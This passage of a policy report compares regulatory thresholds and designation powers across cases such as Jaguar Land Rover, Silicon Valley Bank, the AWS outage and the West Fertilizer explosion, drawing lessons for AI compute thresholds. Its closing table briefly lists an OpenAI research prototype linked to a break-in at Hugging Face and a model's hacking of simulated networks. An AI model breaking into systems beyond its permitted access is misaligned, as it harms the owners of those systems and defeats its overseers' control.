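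On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on cyber incidents involving AI, with the stated aim of understanding how they happen and preventing them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a clause from the same month would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Such a power could apply to a developer whether or not it supplied a hospital or a power company.

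### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which belongs to India's Tata Motors, shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. Its British factories stopped making cars for about five weeks and began a gradual restart on 8 October.

Later that month the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit set up by the insurance industry to measure major cyber incidents, estimated the attack's cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion. It thought the attack had affected more than 5,000 British organisations, including suppliers, dealers and local businesses. The centre rated it category 3 on a scale that runs to 5.

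The estimate came from a model of how the loss of production spread. The centre began with JLR's own losses, which it put at about £108 million for each week that the company made almost 5,000 fewer cars than usual. It then added the effects on several tiers of suppliers, on dealers and on the local economy. Production hadn't fully recovered, so the centre assumed it would return to normal in January 2026. It gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and warned that the cost could be higher if the attack had damaged the systems that control factory machinery.

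JLR bore more than half of the loss, or at least £950 million. Five weeks at £108 million a week come to £540 million, so more than £400 million of JLR's share must have come from the slow restart and other costs. The rest of the total loss, up to £950 million, fell on other organisations. Across 5,000 of them, that averages at most £190,000 each, but the average is a poor guide to the losses of a small parts maker that sold most of its output to JLR.

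The government considered the danger to suppliers serious enough that in September it offered to guarantee a £1.5 billion commercial loan to help JLR support its supply chain. The taxpayer thus took on some of the financial risk from an attack on a company that had no duties under the 2018 Regulations.

### Whether the new law would reach a car maker

The five conditions give very different results for Synnovis and JLR:

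| Condition | Synnovis | Jaguar Land Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supplier to a regulated organisation | Yes, to two NHS trusts | Possibly, if such an organisation buys its vehicles directly |
| Relies on computer systems for that supply | Yes | Yes |
| An incident could disrupt a regulated service | Yes, hospital care | Very unlikely |
| That disruption would significantly affect the economy or daily life | Probably | No |
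| Not already covered for the same service | Yes | Yes |

The fourth condition counts only the effects of disruption to an essential, digital or managed service, so it doesn't cover JLR, even though £1.9 billion is a significant loss to the economy. The effect on car factories and their suppliers doesn't count. A power company might buy Land Rovers for its engineers, but a delay in delivering new ones wouldn't cut off anyone's electricity.

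Some of JLR's suppliers could still come under the new rules. Tata Consultancy Services, which provides much of JLR's IT, would probably be covered as a managed service provider. It would then have to protect the systems it uses to provide those services, but JLR would have no corresponding duties for its factories.

Part 3 of the bill would also let ministers cover car makers, by making regulations that specify further activities as essential. Baroness Berger wanted to require ministers to use this power for education, and two Conservative peers, Viscount Camrose and Lord Markham, proposed a wider review. Their amendment would have given the government a year to assess whether to cover more "strategically important entities", using criteria that could include turnover, number of employees and importance to supply chains. JLR would be an obvious candidate under any of these criteria.

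### The argument for leaving such companies out

A minister told the Commons committee that the bill should deal with immediate threats to daily life, such as a loss of electricity, water or hospital care, where people have little or no alternative. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*, the minister accepted that food suppliers and car makers should protect themselves too, but wanted to avoid unnecessary burdens where other measures were available. The government had written to the companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large London-listed companies, urging them to strengthen their defences.

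This is a reasonable way to set priorities. Someone who can't buy a Range Rover for five weeks can wait or buy another car, but a patient who needs a blood transfusion can't wait. JLR also had a strong financial reason to protect itself, since it bore most of the cost. If the Regulations covered every company whose failure could cost the economy a billion pounds, regulators would have to supervise large parts of manufacturing and retail, and might have less time for hospitals and power companies.

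But the argument covers only a company's customers. JLR's customers had alternatives, while many of its suppliers didn't, because a factory that makes seats for one model can't sell them to another car maker the following week. The bill would require regulators to ask whether a company's customers have alternatives, but not whether its suppliers do. JLR had little reason to consider its suppliers' losses when it decided how much to spend on security, and the suppliers couldn't check its systems.

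The alternative measures are also weak for a company like JLR. Companies can ignore letters, and JLR isn't in the FTSE 350 because its shares aren't listed in London. The government could probably deal with the largest such companies without putting them under the full Regulations, for example by requiring them to test whether they can restore production after an attack and to report the results. That would cost much less than full supervision, and the government could start with the companies that have the most suppliers.

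### Critical third parties in finance

Britain already has a similar designation power in finance. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. This is close to a direct test of how much the financial system depends on a supplier, and it applies whether or not the supplier is a financial company.

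The detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025. A designated company must identify what its important services depend on, test whether it can keep those services running during a disruption, and report serious incidents to the financial regulators. The banks remain responsible for their own arrangements with the company.

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted websites and apps around the world. It began in Virginia, where an automated system deleted the internet address records for one of the company's database services. Services that relied on the database then failed too. In Britain the outage affected customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, as well as the tax authority's website.

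The Treasury hadn't designated AWS, or any other company, although the rules had been in force for almost ten months. Meg Hillier, chair of the Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to the government to ask why. Designation would have let the regulators ask in advance which British banking services depended on AWS's systems in Virginia, and require AWS to test what would happen if those systems failed. It might not have prevented the software fault there.

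The 2018 Regulations already covered cloud providers such as AWS, so the gap here was different from the one in the Synnovis case. The new bill wouldn't close it, because a regulator couldn't designate a cloud company as a critical supplier for a service that the Regulations already cover. The Treasury would still have to make a decision before the banks' dependence on AWS could be supervised.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee reported that the Treasury still hadn't designated any companies, and urged it to designate the AI and cloud companies critical to finance. Parliament had granted this power more than two years earlier, and one of its main reasons was the banks' reliance on a few cloud companies.

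## Silicon Valley Bank and a threshold that had been raised

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023 after a run on its deposits. Its parent company had about $212 billion in assets, less than the $250 billion at which American law automatically applies stricter rules for large banks. Until 2018 that threshold had been $50 billion. Yet two days after the bank closed, the government decided it had to protect all of SVB's depositors to keep the financial system stable. The Federal Reserve later estimated how SVB would have fared under the old rules, so the case offers unusually detailed evidence of what happens when lawmakers raise a threshold.

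### Asset size as a proxy

A bank's failure can spread because other banks have lent to it, because businesses lose their cash and credit, or because depositors elsewhere panic. Nobody can measure that danger directly in advance. Total assets are a convenient proxy because banks already report them every quarter and a larger bank usually has more customers and creditors.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, to impose "enhanced" standards on parent companies of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. These standards covered capital, ready cash, stress tests and plans for winding the company up. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed choose to apply the standards from $100 billion, according to the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

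In 2019 the Fed used that discretion to sort large banks into four categories. Category I contains the eight American banks that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. A bank enters Category II at $700 billion, or at $100 billion if it also has more than $75 billion in cross-border activity, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Category III starts at $250 billion, and most other banks above $100 billion are in Category IV, which has the lightest rules. The Fed also considers a bank's short-term borrowing from financial markets, its business outside banking and its off-balance-sheet commitments. None of these measures shows how fast a bank is growing or directly shows what share of its deposits is uninsured, and SVB was extreme in both respects.

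### Rules that arrived late

SVB's parent company had $51 billion in assets at the end of 2017, just above the old threshold. During the pandemic, investors poured money into start-ups, which deposited much of it with SVB. The company's assets tripled in two years, from $71 billion to $211 billion.

| Year | Assets at year-end | Rules that applied to SVB | What the earlier rules would have added |
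|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $57 billion | A yearly stress test run by the company, for the last time | Further company-run tests, including one at mid-year |
| 2019 | $71 billion | No enhanced standards | A capital plan by April and a duty to plan for its own winding-up from July |
| 2020 | $116 billion | No enhanced standards yet | A yearly stress test run by the Fed |
| 2021 | $211 billion | Category IV, once average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion | A duty to count unrealised losses on some bonds against capital |
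| 2022 | $212 billion | Monthly liquidity reports, a capital plan and, from the third quarter, internal liquidity tests | The full liquidity requirement and more frequent internal tests |

When SVB failed, more rules were due to apply to it. The Fed had exempted Category IV banks from its main liquidity requirement unless they had at least $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. SVB passed that figure in December 2022 and would have had until the fourth quarter of 2023 to comply with a reduced version of the requirement. The Fed's first stress test of the bank was due in 2024. The capital requirement based on that test would have taken effect in October 2024, more than 18 months after the failure.

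The full version of the old liquidity requirement applied to companies with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB reached the foreign-exposure threshold in the second quarter of 2020, when its assets were still far below $250 billion. For liquidity, removing that threshold therefore mattered more than raising the asset threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. Removing it was also largely the regulators' choice, because the 2018 law left the Fed free to apply strict rules to a bank with more than $100 billion in assets.

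### The run and the systemic-risk exception

SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. More than 90 percent of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 per customer that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did.

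Over two days, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew or tried to withdraw $142 billion, according to Russo (2023), the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. That was about four-fifths of the deposits the bank had held at the end of 2022. About $42 billion left on 9 March. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, before it could pay out most of the remaining withdrawal requests.

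The FDIC must normally handle a failed bank by the method that costs its insurance fund least, so uninsured depositors usually bear some of the losses. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) describes an exception for systemic risk. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the Fed's must recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find that the cheapest method would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability". Officials invoked the exception on 12 March for SVB and for Signature Bank, a smaller New York bank that regulators closed the same day.

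The FDIC estimated in 2024 that the two failures would cost its fund $22.5 billion, including $19.2 billion for protecting uninsured depositors. It has since lowered its estimate for the uninsured depositors to $16.7 billion. Other banks have to repay that part, and the FDIC charged it to the 110 that each had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits. The final cost depends on what the FDIC recovers as it finishes winding up the two failed banks.

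The two banks had $231.1 billion in uninsured deposits in 2022, so the cost of protecting them comes to

16.7 / 231.1 ≈ 7.2 percent

The share is somewhat higher for depositors who remained when the banks closed, because many had already left. Losses of this size would have hurt start-ups, but officials were more worried that uninsured depositors at other banks would run too.

The Fed had therefore placed SVB in the lightest of its four regulatory categories, and within days of the run it helped declare the bank's failure a systemic risk. During the 2008 crisis, officials had invoked the systemic-risk exception for only three individual banks, Wachovia, Citigroup and Bank of America, all among the country's four largest. Few people had thought SVB or Signature was too big to fail.

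Part of the explanation is that an asset threshold is a guess, made years ahead, about how much damage one bank's failure would do, whereas the exception depends on conditions at the time. In March 2023, many other banks also had bonds that had lost value and large depositors who could move their money within hours. The Congressional Research Service thinks that the failure of the two banks would have posed little risk in isolation. A bank too small to do much damage by itself can still start a panic because other banks resemble it, and measuring its size would not reveal that risk.

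The declaration doesn't prove that a wider crisis would have followed, since officials with broad emergency powers may act before they need to. Other banks might have withstood the withdrawals. The rescue may also have encouraged depositors to take less care in choosing a bank. But if officials are going to protect all the depositors of a bank this size, they have good reason to supervise it closely before it fails.

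### Whether the old rules would have saved the bank

In an April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks, and its own supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and then doing too little about the ones they found. The review's criticism of the 2019 changes and of a shift to less assertive supervision was more controversial. Michael Barr, who led the review, was judging his predecessor's policy as well as his own staff's work. He had taken over supervision at the Fed in July 2022 from Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes, according to KQED.

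The review concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

The most useful evidence concerns the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money it could expect to lose in a bad month:

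liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets / expected net outflow over 30 days of stress

Under the full requirement, a bank's liquidity coverage ratio must be at least 100 percent. The Fed estimated that SVB would have fallen short at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. In December its ratio was about 91 percent, and by the end of February it was 82.6 percent, which left the bank about $14 billion short. SVB would have passed every month under the reduced version, which counts only 70 percent of the expected outflow.

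Meeting the full requirement wouldn't have given SVB enough cash for the run. The February shortfall implies that the rule expected it to lose, over 30 days, about

14 / (1 − 0.826) ≈ $80 billion

Customers asked to withdraw $142 billion in two days, so SVB would have needed a ratio of nearly 180 percent. Russo puts the necessary ratio at 200 percent, twice the old requirement, and concludes that the 2018 law didn't cause the failure. *What we are learning from the collapse of SVB and Signature* (2023), by the law firm Clifford Chance, cites research showing that SVB could have complied by exchanging some of its bonds for long-dated securities of the highest grade. Those securities would also have lost value when interest rates rose.

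SVB's problem may have been turning liquid assets into cash as well as holding too few of them. By the same calculation, it had about $66 billion in qualifying assets at the end of February, more than customers withdrew on 9 March, yet it ran out of cash that day. The full requirement would also have made the bank regularly test whether it could turn those assets into cash, which might have helped more than another $14 billion in bonds.

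The old capital rules look less useful. They would have made SVB count $1.9 billion of unrealised losses, which would have cut its main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still above the 7 percent minimum (including a standard buffer). Neither the old rules nor the new ones counted losses on bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity. Those losses were about $15 billion, more than the $13.7 billion of capital in the ratio.

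It is harder to judge whether stress tests would have helped. Under the old rules the Fed would have tested SVB every year from 2020, but its severe scenarios in those years assumed very low interest rates, whereas rising rates hurt the bank. The company-run tests might have helped more, because SVB would have had to include risks specific to its business.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepts in *A mea culpa from the Fed* that managers and supervisors failed, but it blames inflation and the Fed's interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 law. Rising rates explain why the bonds lost value, but not why SVB collapsed when most banks facing the same rates survived.

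A better argument against blaming the thresholds is that supervisors already had what they needed to act. Even under the lighter rules, SVB had to run its own liquidity stress tests, which it failed because it held too few liquid assets. The Fed also received monthly liquidity data. Barr conceded that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed'*).

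The main argument for the old rules is that they would have put pressure on SVB earlier. The bank would have fallen short of the full liquidity requirement for a year before the run and would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter. Managers might have raised capital or changed the bank's investments while they still had time. But as the Fed acknowledges, they might also have avoided the requirement by keeping foreign exposure below $10 billion.

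The old rules probably wouldn't have saved SVB once the run had begun, but they could have kept it from becoming so vulnerable. The Fed's figures don't show whether they would have, because the figures describe the bank as it was, and nobody knows how managers whose bank fell short in its own tests would have responded to an official requirement.

Daniel Tarullo and Jeremy Stein, two former Fed governors, and their co-authors have proposed applying the full liquidity requirement to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, instead of $250 billion. According to American Banker's *Former Fed officials*, they would also make banks pledge enough assets to the Fed's emergency lending facility to cover their uninsured deposits, so that they could borrow quickly in a run. This second measure fits SVB's weakness much better because it depends on how much money could leave the bank rather than on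 the bank's size.

### Proposals to raise the thresholds again

Since 2025, American regulators have mostly moved towards higher thresholds. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its stricter risk-management standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The FDIC has proposed doubling, to $100 billion, the size at which a bank must submit information on how it could be wound up, as Orrick (2026) reported in July.

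Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as head of supervision at the Fed, suggested in January 2026 that thresholds should rise with nominal GDP, the size of the economy without adjusting for inflation. According to Risk.net's *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, the precise increase would be 41.8 percent. The two main thresholds would become

$100 billion × 1.418 ≈ $142 billion

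$250 billion × 1.418 ≈ $355 billion

Five banks would leave Category III, and two others, Synchrony and Flagstar, would no longer count as large banks.

Thirteen Republican senators supported indexing the thresholds in February. Their *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (Scott, Crapo, Rounds and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed thresholds gradually cover banks that have grown only because the economy has, and that banks hold back lending to avoid crossing a threshold. There is some evidence that banks try to stay below thresholds. A J.P. Morgan analyst cited by Banking Dive thinks US Bancorp has been selling assets to delay reaching $700 billion.

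The senators are right that a bank that grows at the same rate as the economy hasn't become more important to it. But indexing would only keep the proxy as accurate as it was in 2019. SVB's growth had little to do with inflation, and the bank would have exceeded even a $142 billion threshold in 2021. Indexing also wouldn't shorten the transition periods or account for uninsured deposits.

EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed was preparing to update the fixed-dollar thresholds in rules it alone controls, and then to adjust them every five years. It isn't clear whether the proposal will include the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds. Both are in the 2018 law, and the Fed shares responsibility for many of the rules that use them. A House committee has passed a bill to index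 them, and *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reported in September on plans for a Senate indexing bill. Neither threshold appears to have changed by early December.

Under a 2026 law, whenever officials use the systemic-risk exception in a rescue, the failed bank's regulator must now report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

### What the case suggests about compute thresholds

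If the European Commission raised its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, it would rely more on designating individual models, much as the 2018 banking law relied on the Fed's discretion. The Fed could have applied stricter rules to SVB from 2021 and had regular data on the bank, but it applied only the rules for the bank's category. The Commission would know less about a model below its threshold than the Fed knew about SVB, because the developer might never report the model. It should therefore decide in advance who will look for models to designate and what information they will get.

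SVB's failure isn't a reason to keep the threshold at 10^25. The old banking rules might not have saved the bank, and the AI Act's duties might likewise do little for models between 10^25 and 10^26. Before it decides, the Commission could check what risks developers had found or reduced because of those duties in the models that would leave the strictest tier. The Fed made a similar check after SVB failed.

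The argument for indexing bank thresholds to economic growth is weaker for compute thresholds. A dollar threshold that rises with the economy can keep covering roughly the same kinds of bank, because growth doesn't make a bank of a given relative size more dangerous. But better algorithms keep increasing what a model trained with a given amount of compute can do, so raising a compute threshold would exclude models more capable than those the original threshold covered.

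The transition periods are more directly relevant to AI regulation. SVB tripled in size in two years and failed before several of its new duties began, and AI models can change faster than that. The AI Act largely avoids this delay by requiring notification within two weeks, but the revenue test in California and New York doesn't, because it uses the previous year's sales.

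## The West Fertilizer explosion and a regime that relied on self-reporting

On 17 April 2013, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer company in the town of West, Texas, killing 15 people. A federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), required sites with dangerous chemicals to report themselves, but the company never did, and the officials in charge didn't know the site existed. CFATS is the closest older parallel to a compute threshold with a duty to notify, because it too relied on each site to recognise that it had reached a threshold and tell the government.

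### How the programme found its sites

The Department of Homeland Security's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) listed 322 "chemicals of interest" and set threshold quantities for them. One chemical could have several thresholds, depending on whether the danger was release, theft or sabotage. The department's first draft had set some thresholds at "any amount", according to Government Technology, but the final rule replaced these with numbers to focus on high-risk sites. The threshold for propane was 60,000 pounds, and sites didn't have to count tanks of 10,000 pounds or less.

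A site that reached a threshold had to complete an online form called a Top-Screen, however briefly it held the chemical. The department then estimated how much harm an attack could do and either released the site from further duties or provisionally placed it in one of four risk tiers. Sites in a tier had to assess their weaknesses. Those that the department then confirmed as high-risk also had to write a security plan for it to inspect and approve. The department received more than 50,000 forms in roughly the programme's first eight years, but in September 2015 it classed only 3,182 sites as high-risk.

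This two-step design, much like the one Heim and Koessler propose for AI, put little burden on harmless sites caught by the first step, which only had to fill in a form. But the department couldn't evaluate a site that never submitted the form.

### The explosion

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, gives the fullest account in its final report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The company sold fertilizer to local farmers and kept 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in plywood bins inside a wooden building. Ammonium nitrate doesn't burn by itself, but it makes fires more intense and can explode if it gets hot in a confined space or becomes contaminated.

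Residents reported smoke at about 7:29 p.m., and the explosion came about 20 minutes later. The leaders of the volunteer fire department were considering a total evacuation, but neither believed that the fertilizer would explode. The explosion killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016) puts the cost at about $230 million, including damage to schools, homes and a nursing home.

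The explosion could have been much worse. A school stood about 550 feet from the centre of the blast, but its pupils had gone home for the day. The blast also overturned a railcar carrying another 100 tons of ammonium nitrate, which did not detonate.

### The missing report

The board estimates that the company had at most 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate in its building, against a reporting threshold of 2,000 pounds for this kind of fertilizer:

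120,000 / 2,000 = 60

The board therefore concludes that the company had broken the rule. *Chemical Safety* (2014), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is less certain. The 2,000-pound threshold concerned theft, so it counted only fertilizer in transportable containers. The department told GAO that it had not visited the site after the explosion and didn't know how the company had stored the fertilizer. The board's own description of large wooden bins supports this doubt.

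The 60-fold figure makes the case look simpler than it was, because the threshold depended on packaging as well as weight. The company may still have had to report, since the railcar might have counted as a transportable container. The site also had 17 tons of anhydrous ammonia, and Patrick Meehan, who chaired a congressional hearing on the explosion, said the department considered both chemicals high-risk.

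The department had strong powers over sites that didn't report, but only if it knew about them. It could tell an individual site to submit the form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculating the screening threshold quantity by security issue* (2022) and a neighbouring provision, it could also treat a site that didn't respond as "presumptively high risk", fine it or order it to close.

The company may not have known about the programme. Bennie Thompson, who had drafted the original legislation, told the hearing that sites had to follow the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, to learn of their duties. Small rural businesses, unlike large companies, often have no staff to do this, according to his statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *West Fertilizer, Off the Grid* (2014).

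The company's record fits this explanation. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the company for failing to renew its risk plan for ammonia, and the company hired an insurer to write a new one. When Texas inspectors found that it lacked an air permit, it corrected that too. It submitted the security form after the explosion, once officials told it to, and the department didn't penalise it. A letter a few years earlier would probably have prompted it to file. A company that deliberately hid its stock would have been harder to deal with, because the department would have needed evidence from someone else.

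### What other authorities already knew

That evidence existed because a 1986 emergency planning law requires many sites to send an annual inventory of hazardous chemicals to state and local authorities and the fire department. On its form for 2012, the West company reported 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, according to GAO. But states didn't have to share the forms with federal agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security didn't routinely get them.

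The state's data would have given the Department of Homeland Security little warning about the ammonium nitrate, because the company had left it off its forms for 2000 to 2011. Ammonia was a better clue, because the company had reported it to the state every year since 2000 and registered it with the EPA in 1999, 2006 and 2011. The department had used the EPA's database to look for sites missing from its own programme, but it still hadn't found this one.

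GAO compared three lists of Texas sites with ammonium nitrate, two from state agencies and one from the department. Together they contained 189 sites, of which 52 had reported to the department and 17 were on all three lists. In Alabama, the state and the department together knew of 91 sites, of which 37 had reported to both. No single authority had a complete list. Each list had its own thresholds and exemptions, so these figures don't show how many sites broke the law.

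After the explosion, the department compared its records with Texas's and sent letters to 106 sites that might have failed to report. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or didn't meet the criteria. Resolving each of these false alarms took little more than a letter and a reply. The department could have made the same comparison before the explosion.

An AI regulator could look for unreported training runs in a similar way. The European Commission could check whether it has received a notification for each model that developers disclose under California's law and sell in the EU. For models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which that law doesn't cover, it would need indirect evidence, such as export licences for AI chips, electricity connections for data centres or cloud companies' records, if it could get them. These would show that a company had enough computing power for a large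 run, but not that it carried one out, so the Commission would have to ask, and many companies would have a good explanation. Training runs are also harder to detect by inspection than stored fertilizer, because the chips can be doing other work a day after a run ends. Still, a written answer would give the Commission something to check, which would partly address the complaint in November's open letter that the AI Act's strictest duties depend on self-declaration.

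Information about a hazard is useful only if someone acts on it. The West company's ammonia alone should have put it in the county's emergency plan, but local officials left it out because they misunderstood an exemption for fertilizer that retailers sell to farmers. The board also found that the company hadn't attended a meeting of the county's emergency planning committee in more than 21 years.

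### Safety rules that left ammonium nitrate out

The security programme listed ammonium nitrate, but the two main federal rules for preventing chemical accidents did not, so even an honest company could have stored any amount of it without being subject to them.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued one of these rules in 1992. It chose reactive chemicals with the two highest danger ratings, 3 and 4, but left out ammonium nitrate, which had a rating of 3. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities".

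OSHA's rule did list ammonia, with a threshold of 10,000 pounds, and the West company had 34,000. The company was exempt as a retailer, which OSHA defined as any business that earned more than half its income from direct sales to end users. The exemption depended on who bought the ammonia rather than how dangerous it was to store. If the rule had applied, the company would have had to study where its ammonia tanks stood in relation to other hazards, and might have noticed the ammonium nitrate nearby.

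The EPA has a similar rule for protecting the public. When the agency drew up its list of covered chemicals in the early 1990s, it considered reactive chemicals such as ammonium nitrate but decided it could not adequately estimate their effects beyond a site's boundary. The rule covered the West company only for ammonia. The company's 2011 plan discussed toxic leaks and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion.

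The EPA also had a fallback in the Clean Air Act, which gives companies with extremely hazardous substances a general duty to prevent accidents, even if a substance isn't on the agency's list. The board thinks the EPA could probably have used this duty against the company, but the agency never did. Like the Commission's power to designate AI models below the compute threshold, the duty was of little use unless officials looked for cases.

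One older OSHA rule did cover the storage of ammonium nitrate. It had changed little since 1971 and still allowed wooden buildings. Before the explosion, only one OSHA inspection had led to a fertilizer site being cited for breaking the rule. Officials told GAO that they had no data showing which sites to inspect. Unlike the security programme, the rule didn't require anyone to report, so a site could be covered by it and still go unnoticed.

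Other countries had dealt with the problem more directly. Canada required a risk assessment and an emergency plan for any site with at least 22 tons of ammonium nitrate. West Fertilizer had about twice that much in its building.

### Whether the security programme could have prevented the explosion

CFATS was meant to stop terrorists from attacking chemical sites or stealing from them. Meehan told the hearing that the programme was "not directly implicated", because the explosion was probably an accident. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board argues that a visit from the department might have drawn attention to how the company stored its fertilizer and involved the local emergency services.

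The Department of Homeland Security probably wouldn't have inspected the West company by April 2013 unless it had considered the site one of its most dangerous. According to the department's *Statement for the Record* (2013), the programme covered 4,298 sites in July 2013, six years after it began, and the department had inspected only 358 to check their security plans. It had inspected 97 of the 1,228 sites in the third tier and none of the 2,426 in the lowest. It might also have released the company from the programme after reading the form. Thompson pointed out that a propane plant in Florida had exploded that same week, and the department had not considered it high-risk.

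When the board published its report, investigators were still considering faulty wiring, a golf cart and arson as possible causes of the fire. In May 2016 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives said that someone had set it deliberately. If so, better control over who could enter the site might have helped, though a security plan would not have made the wooden bins safer.

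Accident rules would have addressed the danger more directly. The board thinks an immediate evacuation would probably have saved lives, and most of those who died had come to fight the fire. An emergency plan with instructions for firefighters to keep away from burning ammonium nitrate could have prevented many of these deaths even if the building had still exploded.

### What changed and what lapsed

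President Obama signed Executive Order 13650 on 1 August 2013, the day of the hearing. It directed agencies to share information and modernise their rules, according to *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* (Federal Working Group on Executive Order 13650, 2014). The EPA held 32 workshops for local planning committees, and OSHA gave its inspectors clearer guidance on storing ammonium nitrate.

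By January 2016, neither OSHA nor the EPA had yet added ammonium nitrate to the list of chemicals covered by its main accident rule. OSHA had narrowed the retail exemption in 2015, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in September 2016 because the agency had skipped the formal rulemaking process. The Chemical Safety Board could only make recommendations. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported the board's finding that 83 percent of the 40 Texas sites storing ammonium nitrate fertilizer were still within a quarter of a mile of a home.

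The security programme then ended on 28 July 2023 because Congress had not renewed its legal authority. The House had voted 409 to 1 for renewal, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios (2023). About 3,300 high-risk sites no longer had to follow the rules, according to a government notice in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). CISA, which by then ran the programme, could no longer inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals.

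Four months later, CISA estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security* (2023). It could only estimate the number because new sites no longer had to send it the form. It also said that the government had not checked about 36,000 people for links to terrorism before sites decided whether to give them access to the chemicals.

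In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* described the programme as discontinued and said that high-risk sites were now responsible for managing their own security risks. CISA offers voluntary help, but its chemical-sector staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 financial years. In May 2026, CISA was still exploring whether it could restore the terrorism checks under another law.

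## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A lower threshold would not have brought the West company to the government's attention, because the company never filed the form. The level of the threshold wasn't the main problem in most of the other cases either. The table groups the cases by what went wrong.

| Case | Test used | Why it missed | Harm or risk | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
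| Silicon Valley Bank | $250 billion in assets, previously $50 billion | Number raised, and new duties arrived late | Bank run and emergency rescue | Regulators have proposed raising several thresholds further |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro under American state laws | 10^26 FLOP | Proxy came apart from the risk: hacking skill took less compute | Attacks on simulated networks; the weights are public | None |
| Invented start-up under the same laws | 10^26 FLOP, then $500 million in revenue | Proxy came apart from the risk: sales say little about danger | No duty to report an alarming test result | California's yearly reviews begin by January 2027 |
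| ESM3 | General-purpose model | Definition excluded a specialised model | Possible help with biological weapons, which experts dispute | None |
| OpenAI's research prototype | Release on the EU market | Definition may exclude models for internal use | Break-in at Hugging Face | The Commission has questioned OpenAI |
| Jaguar Land Rover | List of essential services | Definition excluded car making | About £1.9 billion | A bill would let ministers add activities |
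| Change Healthcare | Federal list of important entities | List omitted a central organisation | Medical payments disrupted nationwide | Broader definition in 2024 |
| Synnovis | Operator of an essential service | Law stopped at operators and left out suppliers | More than 10,000 postponed appointments; delays contributed to a death | A bill would let regulators designate suppliers |
| West Fertilizer | Quantity of a listed chemical | Nobody reported | 15 deaths, more than 260 injuries | Agencies shared more data; the programme lapsed in 2023 |
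| DeepSeek-V3 | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Designation power apparently unused | Near-frontier abilities, no known damage | Threshold under review |
| Amazon Web Services | Treasury designation | Designation power unused | Outage at several banks | None by January 2026 |

A different numerical threshold would have covered only four of the eleven cases: SVB, K3.1 Pro, the start-up and DeepSeek-V3. The others were outside the regulated category, had already crossed the threshold, or faced a test that didn't use one.

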